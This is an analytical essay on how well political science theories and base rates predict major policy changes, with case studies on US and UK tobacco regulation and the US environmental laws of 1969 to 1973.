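The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones brought the idea of punctuated equilibrium into the study of policy in the early 1990s. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace the pattern to a shortage of attention. Government leaders face thousands of issues and can concentrate on only a few at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities of officials, legislators and interest groups who know the subject and adjust the rules a little each year. Often one interest dominates such a community, helped by a simple, favourable image of the policy that outsiders accept. For years, Americans associated nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise. Opponents then linked it to danger and environmental damage, outsiders became involved, and the specialists lost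 control of the issue.

Once an issue reaches the president and all of Congress, change can reinforce itself. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Attention then moved on, and specialists took over the issue again. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues can't say whether press coverage, public concern or hearings drove the other two. They expect the programmes and agencies created during such a burst of attention to outlast it.

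Between jumps, what researchers call friction keeps policy still. Officials have to notice a problem, agree on what it is, find a solution, and get it past rules that protect existing law, such as the supermajority votes Congress sometimes requires. If a problem grows by one unit a year, a government without friction would adjust its policy by one unit every year. A government that acts only when the gap reaches ten units would do nothing for nine years and then make a change of ten. After ten years both would have the same policy, but someone who watched the second government for only the first nine might conclude that its policy never changes.

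Budgets allow a test, because there are many of them and they come in numbers. Jones and Baumgartner explain in *Policy Punctuations*, a draft book chapter, what small, steady adjustment would look like. This year's policy would be last year's plus an adjustment:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is the sum of many small and independent influences, some pushing up and some pushing down. Sums of that kind follow a bell curve, so yearly budget changes should too. But they don't. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues plotted the yearly percentage changes in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, there were far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones, a shape that statisticians call fat-tailed. Researchers found the same shape in Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium. They also found that congressional hearings, news coverage and new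 bills had thinner tails than laws and budgets. Friction would explain that difference, since it is easier to hold a hearing than to pass a law.

There is strong evidence that large changes are more common than steady adjustment would produce, but fat tails alone do not show why. If half of all programmes typically vary by 2% a year and the other half by 20%, the combined changes will have a sharp peak and fat tails even if each programme's changes follow a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner also accept that cascades could produce the same shape without friction. Some researchers have gone further and claimed that budget changes follow an exact mathematical rule, a power law. In 2020, Jones, Matthias Fatke and Christian Breunig published a warning about how researchers test for this, summarized in Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*.

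### Policy windows and focusing events

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues describe the 1968 crime law as an example of what the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and political conditions mostly develop separately. Reformers may have a bill ready for years while no one is interested in the problem, or the public may be worried when nobody has a workable bill. A window opens when all three coincide. It may close within months, so a reformer who starts drafting a bill only after it opens is probably too late.

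Some opportunities for policy change come on a schedule. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 policy disputes in Washington, including the 2002 farm bill and the renewal of the aviation trust fund in 2000. Both came up because existing arrangements were due for renewal, so a forecaster could have predicted their timing years ahead, though not necessarily the resulting policy changes. But such cases were a small part of what lobbyists worked on.

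Disasters, scandals and banking crises open windows for policy change without warning. Thomas Birkland, who wrote a 1997 book on such "focusing events", emphasized that the public learns of them at about the same time as officials. The specialists who normally handle the issue therefore have no time to play it down. In Belgium in the 1990s, police failures in the case of the child murderer Marc Dutroux forced the governing parties to respond to an issue they could no longer control.

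Not every large change needs a large event. Jones and Baumgartner report that the biggest changes in US budgets do not match outside events in any simple way, because presidents and party leaders amplify some events and let others pass. A forecaster who sees a disaster coming therefore still has to judge whether anyone powerful will make use of it. Pressure can also build up from many small causes, like sand falling on a pile until one more grain starts a landslide.

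### How often does policy change?

The 98 disputes provide a base rate that does not come from famous successes, which is rare in this field. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues randomly selected organizations from legally required lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organization for the most recent federal issue he or she had worked on. The resulting disputes included trade with China and the rates that clinical social workers could charge in nursing facilities. The interviews ran from 1999 to 2002, and the researchers then followed each issue for about four years.

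| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

After four years, policy had not changed on 59% of the issues. Of the 40 issues where it did change, 27 saw significant change. This pattern fits punctuated equilibrium better than steady adjustment. One of the significant changes was to the limit on sulphur in gasoline, which had moved little for many years until the Environmental Protection Agency cut it by 90%, according to a Cato Institute review of the book.

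The table implies that a typical lobbying issue has roughly an 8% chance of significant change each year. The rate for regulatory breakthroughs must be lower, since the researchers counted a change as significant if it mattered a lot to the people it targeted, even when few others noticed. The sample also leans towards issues involving Congress and probably undercounts court cases and technical rules.

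Most signs a forecaster might look for did not help much. The side with more money, members or lobbyists won about half the time. Salience had almost no correlation with change, at 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four. The link looks slightly stronger in the raw counts, with significant change on 14 of the 34 most salient issues and 13 of the other 64. But the issues were grouped this way after seeing the data, and Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues point out that reporters may pay more attention to a bill because it is likely to pass.

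The exception was the president's administration.

| Administration's position | Issues | Significant change within two years | Significant change within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for change | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Defended existing policy | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| All 98 issues | 98 | 17 | 27 |

These numbers are small, and an administration may choose fights it expects to win. Still, a forecaster who knew only the administration's position would have predicted outcomes far better than one who knew which side was richer. An election can change that position. One of the three changes that came despite an administration's opposition, the nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, went ahead after a new president who supported it took office.

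People inside a dispute can misjudge its timing. In 2001 farm groups wanted Congress to relax the trade embargo on Cuba. A Cuban-American lobbyist who opposed them told the researchers that Fidel Castro's regime might soon collapse, and that he expected the situation there to "change dramatically in six months to a year". In late 2007, Castro was ill but alive, and his brother was in charge. The farm groups' allies had reintroduced their bill in every Congress since 2001 and had not come close to passing it. By the end of the study, people had lobbied for six years or more on at least 62 of its 98 issues.

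### What a known rate says about the date

Suppose that a regulatory breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening each year, that the chance never changes, and that a forecaster knows it exactly. The probability that it has happened within t years is

1 − 0.97ᵗ

The probability of still waiting after t years is 0.97^t. It falls to one half at t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.97, so the median wait is about 23 years. It falls to 90% after about 3 years and to 10% after about 76 years, so the middle 80% of waits are between about 3 and 76 years.

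| Years from now | Chance that the breakthrough has happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 30 | 60% |
| 50 | 78% |

Even a forecaster who knew the exact rate could say only that the breakthrough will probably come some time between a few years and many decades from now. At the 8% rate from the lobbying study, the median wait is about 8 years, and the middle 80% of waits still range from about 1 year to 28.

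Real forecasters don't know the exact rate either. Someone who sees one breakthrough in 33 years might estimate a rate of 3% a year, but that record is compatible with anything from under 0.1% to about 17%.

To predict the date of a breakthrough, a forecaster needs a warning sign that sharply raises its chance for a short time. If a sign raises that chance from 3% to 30% a year, the median wait falls to about 2 years, and there is a 90% chance that the breakthrough comes within 7. A tenfold increase is a demanding standard. An administration's support may come close for some issues, though in the lobbying study it raised the two-year rate only about threefold, from 17% to 58%.

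Assuming a constant chance of change might be too pessimistic. If pressure for change builds up while friction holds it back, a breakthrough becomes more likely the longer it is delayed, and a forecaster who could measure the pressure would do much better than one who assumed a constant chance. In the lobbying data, significant change came to 17 of 98 issues in the first two years and to 10 of the remaining 81 in the next two. That slightly lower rate doesn't support the idea that pressure builds up, but the data are too thin to rule it out.

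### Do these theories predict anything?

Critics often complain that punctuated equilibrium, policy windows and focusing events describe past changes well but predict none. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues concede much of this for punctuated equilibrium. They write that accurate predictions will be limited to the level of the whole system, and that individual outcomes can be predicted only for quiet periods or once we know which campaigns succeeded. Jones and Baumgartner call predicting particular events "probably a fool's errand", at least for now. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), they also admit that punctuated equilibrium was never a complete theory of how governments choose.

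The complaint applies more strongly to policy windows. If a law passes, an analyst can always say that a window was open, and if it fails, that the window was closed or that nobody used it in time. Calling an event "focusing" only because attention followed has the same problem. Researchers can test the idea by defining the window in advance, for example as the first year of a new administration or the six months after an accident that kills more than a set number of people, and then counting how often a law follows.

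Punctuated equilibrium theory made two predictions that could have turned out false. It implied that changes in budgets would have fat tails in countries outside the original research, and that changes in laws would have fatter tails than changes in hearings. Policy may also follow regular patterns after a jump. A study of state charter school laws from 1996 to 2014, summarized in Poliscidata's *Post-Punctuation Policy Shifts*, found that later amendments followed predictable patterns.

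System-level prediction is also useful to anyone with many issues at stake. A foundation that funds campaigns on 98 issues like the ones in the lobbying study could expect about 17 significant changes within two years. If the issues were independent, anything between 10 and 24 would be normal, but one election can move several issues at once, so the real range is wider. Even so, the foundation can budget for roughly 17 changes without knowing which issues will change. A campaign with a single issue can't average across issues this way and has only the odds for its own case.

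## Was the turn against smoking foreseen?

In the mid-1960s, 42% of American adults smoked. By 2025 the figure was 9%, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all time low* (2026). The tobacco industry's own advisers saw the trend early, and epidemiologists have forecast the smoking rate fairly well. Informed people were less accurate about laws and court settlements, often expecting them in the wrong year or the wrong form.

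### Which steps were slow and which were sudden

| Step | Date | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's report on smoking and health | January 1964 | Sudden as news, slow in effect |
| Limits on smoking in public places | From 1973 | Slow, city by city and state by state |
| Master Settlement Agreement between cigarette companies and 46 states | November 1998 | Sudden, four and a half years after the first state sued |
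| Law giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco | June 2009 | Slow, 13 years after the agency first claimed that authority |

In a 1964 report, a committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's senior public health doctor, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required a warning on cigarette packets the next year and later banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, but the smoking rate fell by only about half a percentage point a year on average.

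Another Surgeon General's report, in 1972, warned that smoke could also harm the people around a smoker. By 1974 Utah, Nebraska and Connecticut had restricted smoking in some public places, and Arizona had acted too, as The Harvard Crimson's *A Right Not to Smoke* reported at the time. But no state banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars until Delaware did in 2002.

Public opinion was well ahead of these laws. Surveys quoted in SourceWatch's *Public favors smoking restrictions* found that between 1970 and 1975, support for restricting smoking in public rose from 42% to 51% among smokers and from 68% to 82% among people who had never smoked. A forecaster who took these majorities as a sign of imminent bans would have been about 25 years early.

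Officials were too optimistic as well. In the late 1980s the CDC, the federal public health agency, noted a national health objective that all 50 states prohibit smoking in enclosed public places by 1990. Many states still have no comprehensive ban. The objective was a target, not a forecast, but anyone who planned around it would have been badly wrong about the date.

### What the industry's advisers saw

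In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, reported to the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, on public attitudes to smoking. Roper thought the industry could survive the warning labels and the advertising ban, because those measures concerned what smokers did to themselves. But nearly six in ten Americans already believed that smoke was hazardous to non-smokers, and Roper called this "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry" so far.

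Other industry documents from the period also show concern about passive smoking. An archive's description of *Roper Survey 780000 Highlights of the Study* (1978), a handwritten summary, mentions the fear that campaigners would soon convince non-smokers that smoke harmed them. *SOSAS Research Identified the Following Six Issue Areas* (1978), a summary of research on what determined whether the public found smoking acceptable, lists passive smoking first. Staff at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds warned that smoking could not remain acceptable if people saw smokers as "disease spreaders", a phrase quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health and the Social Acceptability of Smoking*.

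Roper got the direction right and identified the argument that would later hurt the industry most, but he gave no date. Local bans spread mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and the first comprehensive state law came 24 years after his report. The forecast also looks better now than it would have in 1978, because people who write about the industry's documents tend to quote the ones that turned out to be right. Several documents agree, which is some reassurance, though the companies shared research and may have been repeating one another.

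Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, tried a more systematic approach in 1995. SourceWatch's *Project Sunrise* describes a scenario exercise in which staff imagined several futures up to 2006 and looked for strategies that would work in each. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* names two of the grimmest scenarios, "Avalanche" and "Blade Runner".

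A blogger transcribed much of the first in scottymt (2010), *Philip Morris Avalanche Scenario*. The source is partisan and the blogger's comments interrupt the text, but the transcript is long enough to check against events.

| In "Avalanche", by October 2006 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Smoking is socially unacceptable and ever more restricted | Largely right |
| Governments raise cigarette taxes repeatedly | Right |
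| The FDA has undisputed control over cigarettes | Right, but in 2009 |
| A deep recession begins in late 1996 | The economy boomed |
| Democrats win both houses of Congress in 1998 | They did so in November 2006 |
| Al Gore becomes president and sets up single-payer health care | Neither happened |

The scenario correctly predicted what would happen to smokers but was mostly wrong about the causes. Its planners expected an economic crisis to make the public look for scapegoats, but most of the restrictions came when the economy was doing fairly well. They also imagined regulators imposing FDA control on a helpless industry, when in fact Philip Morris lobbied for it. PR Watch argues that the proposed rules gave the company most of the measures it wanted, and McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* examines the company's support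 for regulation alongside its efforts to repair its image.

We can't score Philip Morris's scenarios because the company did not attach probabilities to them. The four ranged from "Mostly Sunny" to "Avalanche", so one was likely to resemble the outcome, and hindsight bias makes that one the most memorable. The exercise was meant to prepare the company for several futures, which is a reasonable aim when nobody can tell which one will happen.

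### Did early bans predict later ones?

Local smoking bans are a good place to look for a usable warning sign because hundreds of cities and 50 states faced the same decision at different times. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy from one government to another. If diffusion is strong, a forecaster can use the early adopters to predict which governments are likely to be next.

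Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied three kinds of antismoking law in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) they found evidence of four routes by which one government's choice affects another's:

- Cities learned from earlier adopters, and larger cities did this better.
- Cities worried about competition, for example that diners would go to restaurants in the next town.
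- Cities imitated larger ones, though this effect faded quickly.
- State governments constrained what cities could do.

Their earlier paper, *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), asked whether local laws make a state law more likely. They tended to in states where health groups were strong and legislators worked full time with proper staff. Elsewhere, local laws made a state law less likely, because state legislators felt less need to act once the cities keenest on restrictions had their own.

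So a growing number of city bans should raise a forecaster's estimate in one state and lower it in another. Forecasters can still use this sign because they can look up how strong a state's health groups are. But Shipan and Volden fitted their models to adoptions that had already happened. They showed that early adopters were associated with later ones, but not that someone in 1985 could have listed the next ten states in order.

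The tobacco industry saw the same pattern and acted on it. SourceWatch's *1994 Ellen Merlo speech* describes a Philip Morris executive's plan for pre-emptive laws in all 50 states, which would stop towns from making their own smoking rules. Where such laws passed, they blocked the spread of local rules that a diffusion forecast relies on. A forecast that opponents can also make is less reliable than it looks, because they may use it to prevent the outcome.

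### The bill that failed and the settlement that passed

In early 1994, cigarette makers seemed safe in court. Over four decades, private citizens had brought more than 800 claims against them. The companies had lost two, and appeal courts had reversed both. That May, Mississippi sued on a new theory, that the companies should repay what the state had spent on treating sick smokers. Other states followed. The old base rate was accurate for suits by individual smokers, but the companies could not defend themselves against a state by arguing that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke.

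In June 1997 the tobacco companies and state attorneys general agreed on a national settlement that needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain, a Republican, turned it into a tougher bill that would have raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by $1.10, given the FDA authority over tobacco and cost the industry about $516 billion over 25 years. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it 19 to 1 in April 1998. President Clinton supported it, and his budget already included about $65 billion in expected revenue from tobacco legislation over five years.

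The usual signs of an open policy window were all present: heavy press coverage, embarrassing company documents, a popular cause and a president pushing for change. The companies then withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements that presented the bill as a tax increase. On 17 June, the bill failed when senators voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three votes short of the 60 needed.

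In the lobbying study, significant change occurred within two years on 7 of the 12 issues that had the administration's support. A forecaster using that rate might have given the bill a little better than even odds, though the comparison is rough because those issues came slightly later. Clinton's budget in effect treated the money as certain.

Five months later, on 23 November, the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their marketing and dissolve the Tobacco Institute. The agreement needed no vote in Congress and gave the FDA no new authority. Forecasters reasoning from the same facts could have wrongly predicted that Congress would pass a major tobacco law in 1998, or correctly predicted that the companies would agree to pay the states over $200 billion that year.

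The FDA's authority over tobacco took much longer to establish. The agency claimed it in 1996, and the tobacco companies sued. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had never given the FDA this power, although Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose opinion appears in LSU Law Center's *Reading a case closely*, called tobacco "one of the most troubling public health problems facing our Nation today". A bill to grant the authority failed in 2004, even though Philip Morris supported it, and Congress passed one in 2009, under a new president. At almost any point after 1996, a forecaster could have said the FDA would probably get this authority eventually, but most guesses about the year would have been wrong.

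### Why smoking rates are easier to forecast

In the 1990s, when the decline in smoking seemed to have stopped, Mendez, Warner and Courant (1998) predicted in *Has smoking cessation ceased?* that it would continue for decades even without new policies. They calculated that if people kept starting and quitting at the same rates, the adult smoking rate would fall from 25% to 15–16% by the second quarter of this century. Mendez and Warner (2004), in *Adult Cigarette Smoking Prevalence*, compared the forecast with surveys from 1995 to 2002 and found a close fit (R² = 0.89).

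The model is simple. Let π(t) be the share of adults who smoke after t years. Then

π(t) = F + (π(0) − F) × e^(−(θ + μ)t), with F = λ / (θ + μ)

where λ is the number of new 18-year-old smokers each year as a share of all adults, θ is the share of smokers who quit for good each year, and μ is the smokers' death rate. F is the floor that the smoking rate approaches if none of these change. Each year the rate covers about the same fraction of its remaining distance to the floor.

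*Monitoring the Increase in the U.S. Smoking Cessation Rate* (Méndez, Le and Warner, 2022) put the smoking rate in 2019 at 13.3%, the quitting rate at 5.4% a year and the floor at 3.5%. Those figures imply that θ + μ is about 6.2%, which gives a smoking rate of about 8.4% in 2030. The paper's own figure for 2030 was 8.3%, and the difference is due to rounding.

Suppose the quitting rate had doubled overnight in 2019 and the forecaster had missed it. The model gives 12.7% for 2020 without the doubling and 12.0% with it, so the forecast would have been too high by only 0.7 points after a year. The error is small because most of next year's smokers are this year's smokers, an effect Méndez and colleagues call "long memory". They attribute 64% of the fall between 2013 and 2019 to changes in starting and quitting that happened before 2014.

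Unlike the smoking rate, a Senate vote count is not limited by what it was the year before. Three more senators would have kept the McCain bill alive. Surveys also measure the smoking rate nearly every year, so modellers can correct their mistakes, whereas Congress rarely holds a decisive vote on tobacco.

Even the smoking forecasts weaken over longer periods:

| Forecast | Smoking rate forecast | Comparison |
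|---|---|---|
| Mendez, Warner and Courant, 1998 | 15–16% by 2025–2050 | Reached around 2016 |
| Méndez and colleagues, 2022 | 8.3% in 2030 (range 4.6–16.8%) | 9% in 2025 |
| TwIST model, 2026 | 9.6% in 2030 (range 9.3–9.9%) | 9% in 2025 |

The 1998 forecast correctly predicted that smoking would decline, when many people feared the opposite, but it underestimated how fast. It assumed that behaviour would stay the same, but the quitting rate more than doubled between the early 1990s and the late 2010s. In 2017, Méndez concluded that the official goal of 5% by 2030 was out of reach. Five years later, he and his colleagues called it attainable, though their range included both missing and meeting the goal. The newest forecast, in *Development and validation of the Tobacco Use Individual-level Simulation and Tracking (TwIST) Model* (2026), has a range so narrow that smoking would have to rise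 again from the 9% estimated for 2025 to end up inside it. That survey estimate is preliminary, but the range still looks overconfident.

Méndez and colleagues do not know why quitting sped up. They suggest several possible causes, including taxes, smoke-free laws, e-cigarettes and people having fewer friends who smoke. If laws are part of the cause, a long-range forecast of smoking is also an implicit forecast of legislation, and shares some of its uncertainty.

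### Banning sales to a generation

The newest tobacco laws raise the legal age of sale by one year every year, so people born after a certain date can never legally buy cigarettes. New Zealand was the first country to pass one, in December 2022. It would have banned sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, starting in 2027, and would also have cut the number of shops allowed to sell tobacco by about 90%. Voters replaced the government in October 2023, and the new coalition repealed the law in February 2024, before any of these measures had taken effect.

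That reversal surprised many health campaigners, but a conditional forecast could have anticipated it. The law had passed by 76 votes to 43, with the two main opposition parties against it, so there was clearly a substantial chance of repeal if they won the next election. Polls before the election suggested they had a good chance of winning.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed a similar ban ten days before New Zealand's election. His bill passed its first major vote in the House of Commons by 383 to 67 in April 2024. Five weeks later he called an early election, which left too little time to pass the bill. A forecaster who had given it a 90% chance of becoming law that year would have scored badly despite having good reasons for the forecast. But Labour, which won the election, also supported the ban and introduced its own bill.

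The Tobacco and Vapes Bill became law in late April 2026, according to *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* (Partridge, 2026), a notice from the Association of Directors of Public Health. In *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, Nixon (2026), who runs Philip Morris International's business in the UK and Ireland, calls it the biggest change to British tobacco law in almost two decades and points out that it took almost a thousand days from the first announcement.

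As of early December 2026, only part of the British law is in force. Since 29 October, shops may not sell any vape or nicotine product to under-18s (Department of Health and Social Care, *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes*, 2026). The generational ban starts on 1 January 2027 and covers anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*, 2024, updated in 2026). New Zealand had chosen the same dates. The Maldives' generational ban took effect earlier, in November 2025.

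The policy did spread, but few people would have guessed that the pioneer would drop out while its imitators went ahead. In both countries, the best clue to whether the law would last was how the opposition voted, because a law that the main opposition parties oppose may not survive a change of government. A forecaster in 2023 could not have used that clue to predict that Britain's ban would take until 2026, since the delay came largely from the prime minister's choice of election date.

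## Did anyone foresee the environmental laws?

Restrictions on smoking took decades to spread across the United States, but Congress passed the country's main environmental laws within about four years, between 1969 and 1973. The first was the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies publish the likely environmental effects of major projects. Far stricter laws on air pollution, water pollution and endangered species followed. President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in December 1970. Schroeder notes in *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* that each of the four laws departed sharply from earlier federal law, and that the air and water laws were expensive for industry.

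### What the polls showed

Public concern about pollution rose quickly before most of these laws passed, but how quickly depends on the question that pollsters asked.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Is water pollution a serious problem? | 35% in 1965 | 58% in 1968 |
| Is air pollution a serious problem? | 28% in 1965 | 55% in 1968 |
| Which three of these ten problems should get most government attention? (share choosing pollution) | 17% in 1965 | 53% in April 1970 |
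| What are some of the most important problems at home? (share naming pollution) | 1% in May 1969 | 25% in May 1971 |

The first two rows come from Llewellyn and Peiser's *NEPA and the Environmental Movement* (1973), a history written for the EPA. The third is a Gallup question reported in *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of polls by Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. The last is from the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Protecting the Environment* (1981), a federal study of how the national government's role grew.

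Hazel Erskine, who reviewed the polls on pollution in 1972, called the change a "miracle of public opinion" and wrote that alarm "sprang from nowhere to major proportion in a few short years". This fits the last row, which measures salience, but not the first two. By 1968 the share of people who thought water pollution was serious had risen 23 points in about three years, whereas American attitudes usually change by 2 to 4 points over five years. Someone following those polls would have known the direction of opinion well before Earth Day, the nationwide demonstrations of 22 April 1970.

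Polls on which problems people considered most important were more misleading. In late January 1969 an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and covered miles of beach in crude oil, and television showed volunteers trying to clean dying birds. Historians usually treat the spill as the event that focused public attention on the environment in this period. Yet in May 1969 only 1% of Americans named pollution among the country's most important domestic problems. A forecaster relying on that poll would have concluded that the spill had not mattered.

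Earth Day is hard to judge for the opposite reason. Gallup asked its question just after it, when concern was probably at its height, and had last asked five years before, so nobody can tell how much of the 36-point rise came before Earth Day. The Advisory Commission could not establish whether Earth Day caused the change in opinion or resulted from it.

### What informed people expected

The politicians who would soon compete over pollution hardly mentioned it in the 1968 election. The Republican platform gave it one sentence, according to Llewellyn and Peiser. In 1969 two specialists in environmental politics, Richard Cooley and Geoffrey Wandesforde-Smith, reported signs that public concern about the "environmental crisis" had peaked. They hedged this forecast and attributed it partly to members of Congress and the new administration, but within a year it was plainly wrong.

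In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups whose members each gain a little from a policy find it hard to organize, because each member can leave the work to others. Small groups with a lot at stake, such as car makers, do not have this problem. Clean air benefits everyone slightly and costs a few industries a great deal, so many legal scholars later read the theory as predicting that environmental groups would stay weak and environmental laws would fail. One of them, Peter Schuck, called the growth of such groups a "major predictive failure" for economists of politics. Schroeder thinks this is unfair to Olson, who said only that large groups were at a disadvantage if other things were equal, and who described ways to overcome it. This defence makes the theory harder to refute but less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know beforehand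 when other things will not be equal.

Even the people who passed NEPA misjudged it. The bill attracted little public interest or lobbying, and many members of Congress saw a vote for it as a harmless gesture. A year later, courts had begun to strictly enforce its requirement for impact statements. Congressional aides told the political scientist Richard Liroff that they regretted the law, and one said that it would never have passed "if Congress had known what it was doing". *A Big Agenda* (Vogel 1987) reports that federal agencies had prepared about 12,000 impact statements by the end of the decade.

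### Why politicians outbid each other

Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, was the Senate's leading author of pollution laws and a likely opponent for Nixon in 1972. In early 1970 Nixon proposed national limits on emissions from factories and power stations. Muskie had long opposed such limits because he considered them a matter for the states, and his own bill, introduced in March, changed the existing law only modestly. The House then went further than Nixon, giving the government 30 days to set air quality standards instead of the six months in his bill. In May a group led by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader published a book that blamed Muskie for the weakness of the 1967 law and suggested that he consider resigning his subcommittee chair.

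By September Muskie was backing a bill stronger than either of the others. It required 1975 cars to emit 90% less than 1970 models, although industry did not have the technology. Robert Griffin, a Republican senator, asked him whether the committee had held hearings on that deadline. Muskie said no, and explained that the deadline was based on public health, not on technical or economic feasibility. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and Nixon signed almost the same text in December.

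The political scientist Charles O. Jones called this "speculative augmentation". Normally officials write a policy and then look for a majority. In 1970 they believed a majority already existed for some unspecified strong action, and each guessed how strong it had to be. In 1985 the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian described the contest as a "politicians' dilemma", after the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. As an invented example, suppose two rivals each gain 3 points of political credit if both propose moderate bills. If one proposes a strict bill alone, he gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both propose strict bills, each gains 1, because they share the credit and annoy industry. Whatever the other does, each is better off with the strict bill, so they end up with a law stricter than either wanted.

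Much of this was foreseeable. By 1969 it was clear that Nixon might face Muskie or Henry Jackson, the senator behind NEPA, and that hardly any politician would openly defend pollution. The air law was also due for renewal in 1970, so a forecaster could have predicted with some confidence that a new one would pass that year. The size of the change was much harder to predict. According to the Advisory Commission, the expected next step was a slight expansion of federal enforcement, which is roughly what Muskie proposed in March. Muskie, the bill's main author, could not foresee then what he would support in September, so other people were unlikely to foresee it either.

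Ahlers (2015), in *Origins of the Clean Air Act*, argues that the 1970 law was not a sudden change but grew gradually out of the federal air pollution acts of 1955 to 1967, which would make at least its direction foreseeable. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that heavily developed states had a motive to support federal law. They were already moving towards regulation, and they gained a competitive advantage if Washington imposed minimum standards on less developed states too. A forecaster who accepted this account would have watched state legislatures more closely than presidential rivals. Neither account explains why a modest bill became a drastic one in six months.

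The water law went further still. Nixon proposed to spend $6 billion over three years, the Senate voted 86 to 0 for a bill costing $18 billion, and in October 1972 Congress passed the final version over his veto. The law set a goal of ending all pollutant discharges into navigable waters by 1985, but the country did not meet it.

Public concern did not get every proposal adopted. In 1970 a presidential commission recommended both the EPA and a Department of Natural Resources. The EPA was created by a reorganization plan that took effect because Congress did not reject it. The department required Congress to pass a law, which it never did, although the White House tried again in 1973. Since both proposals had the same sponsor in the same year, a forecaster would have done better to look at how each could be approved than to rely on polls.

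### Downs's cycle as a forecast

In 1972 Anthony Downs published *Up and Down with Ecology*, the article that introduced the "issue-attention cycle". He divided it into five stages:

1. The pre-problem stage, when a problem exists and worries experts but few other people.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, when the public notices and expects a quick solution.
3. Realizing the cost of significant progress.
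4. A gradual decline of intense public interest, as people become discouraged or bored.
5. The post-problem stage, when attention has moved elsewhere but the new agencies and programmes remain.

Downs placed the environment in the third stage and moving towards the fourth. He predicted that it would reach the post-problem stage, but not soon. He argued that pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone, and that companies could pay for reducing it by raising prices, which would provoke less resistance than higher taxes. He therefore forecast a direction and a rough pace, but gave no year.

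He was right that salience would fall. In Harris polls, the share of people who named pollution as one of the biggest problems dropped sharply after 1970, and Resources for the Future reported in the late 1970s that pollution had largely disappeared from such lists. His prediction is less impressive than it looks, because the most vocal demands had already begun to subside in 1971. Salience also fell faster than his "not soon" suggested.

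Support for environmental protection held up in the mid-1970s. Between 1973 and 1976 the share of Americans who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% to 66%, and for water pollution it rose from 40% to 67%. In 1977, after years of heavy new spending, 47% said the government spent too little on the environment and 11% said too much. A forecaster using the thermostat model, in which people want less of a policy once they get more of it, would not expect that increase in support. *Despite Recession Environment Wins Out Over Resource Shortages*, a 1975 article in the Environmental Law Reporter, described surveys in which the public opposed cutting environmental controls despite high unemployment and rising fuel costs, and called the result surprising.

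The trend continued into the second decade. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, reviewed national polls and concluded that support had lasted and had recently risen substantially. The conservative blog Power Line cites Downs as having predicted the slow death of the environmental movement, but his forecast was about attention, and it doesn't match two decades of polls if applied to opinion.

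Public attention to the environment was no easier to predict the second time it rose. In 1990 the economist Hahn, who had just left the staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote that the environment would probably be one of the main issues politicians used in the coming decade. Polls then showed that about two in three Americans favoured more spending on acid rain and toxic waste. According to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion on the Environment*, only 12% named air and water pollution among their top concerns in January 1996, much the same as in other polls that decade.

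The cycle is more useful for predicting what governments do. Hogwood (1985) found that the creation and reorganization of government bodies usually peaks at the same time as public concern or just after it. A campaigner who sees attention surge can therefore expect the best chance of getting a new agency to come soon and be brief.

### Acid rain and the ozone layer

Forecasts of deadlock have often been right for several years and then suddenly wrong. In 1984 the economist Robert Crandall saw no way for Congress to agree on controlling acid rain. He wrote in *An Acid Test for Congress?* that the issue had split the coalitions behind earlier laws and that there were "no replacements in sight". Congress stayed deadlocked until 1990, when it passed a programme to cut the emissions responsible after a new president, George H. W. Bush, had proposed one.

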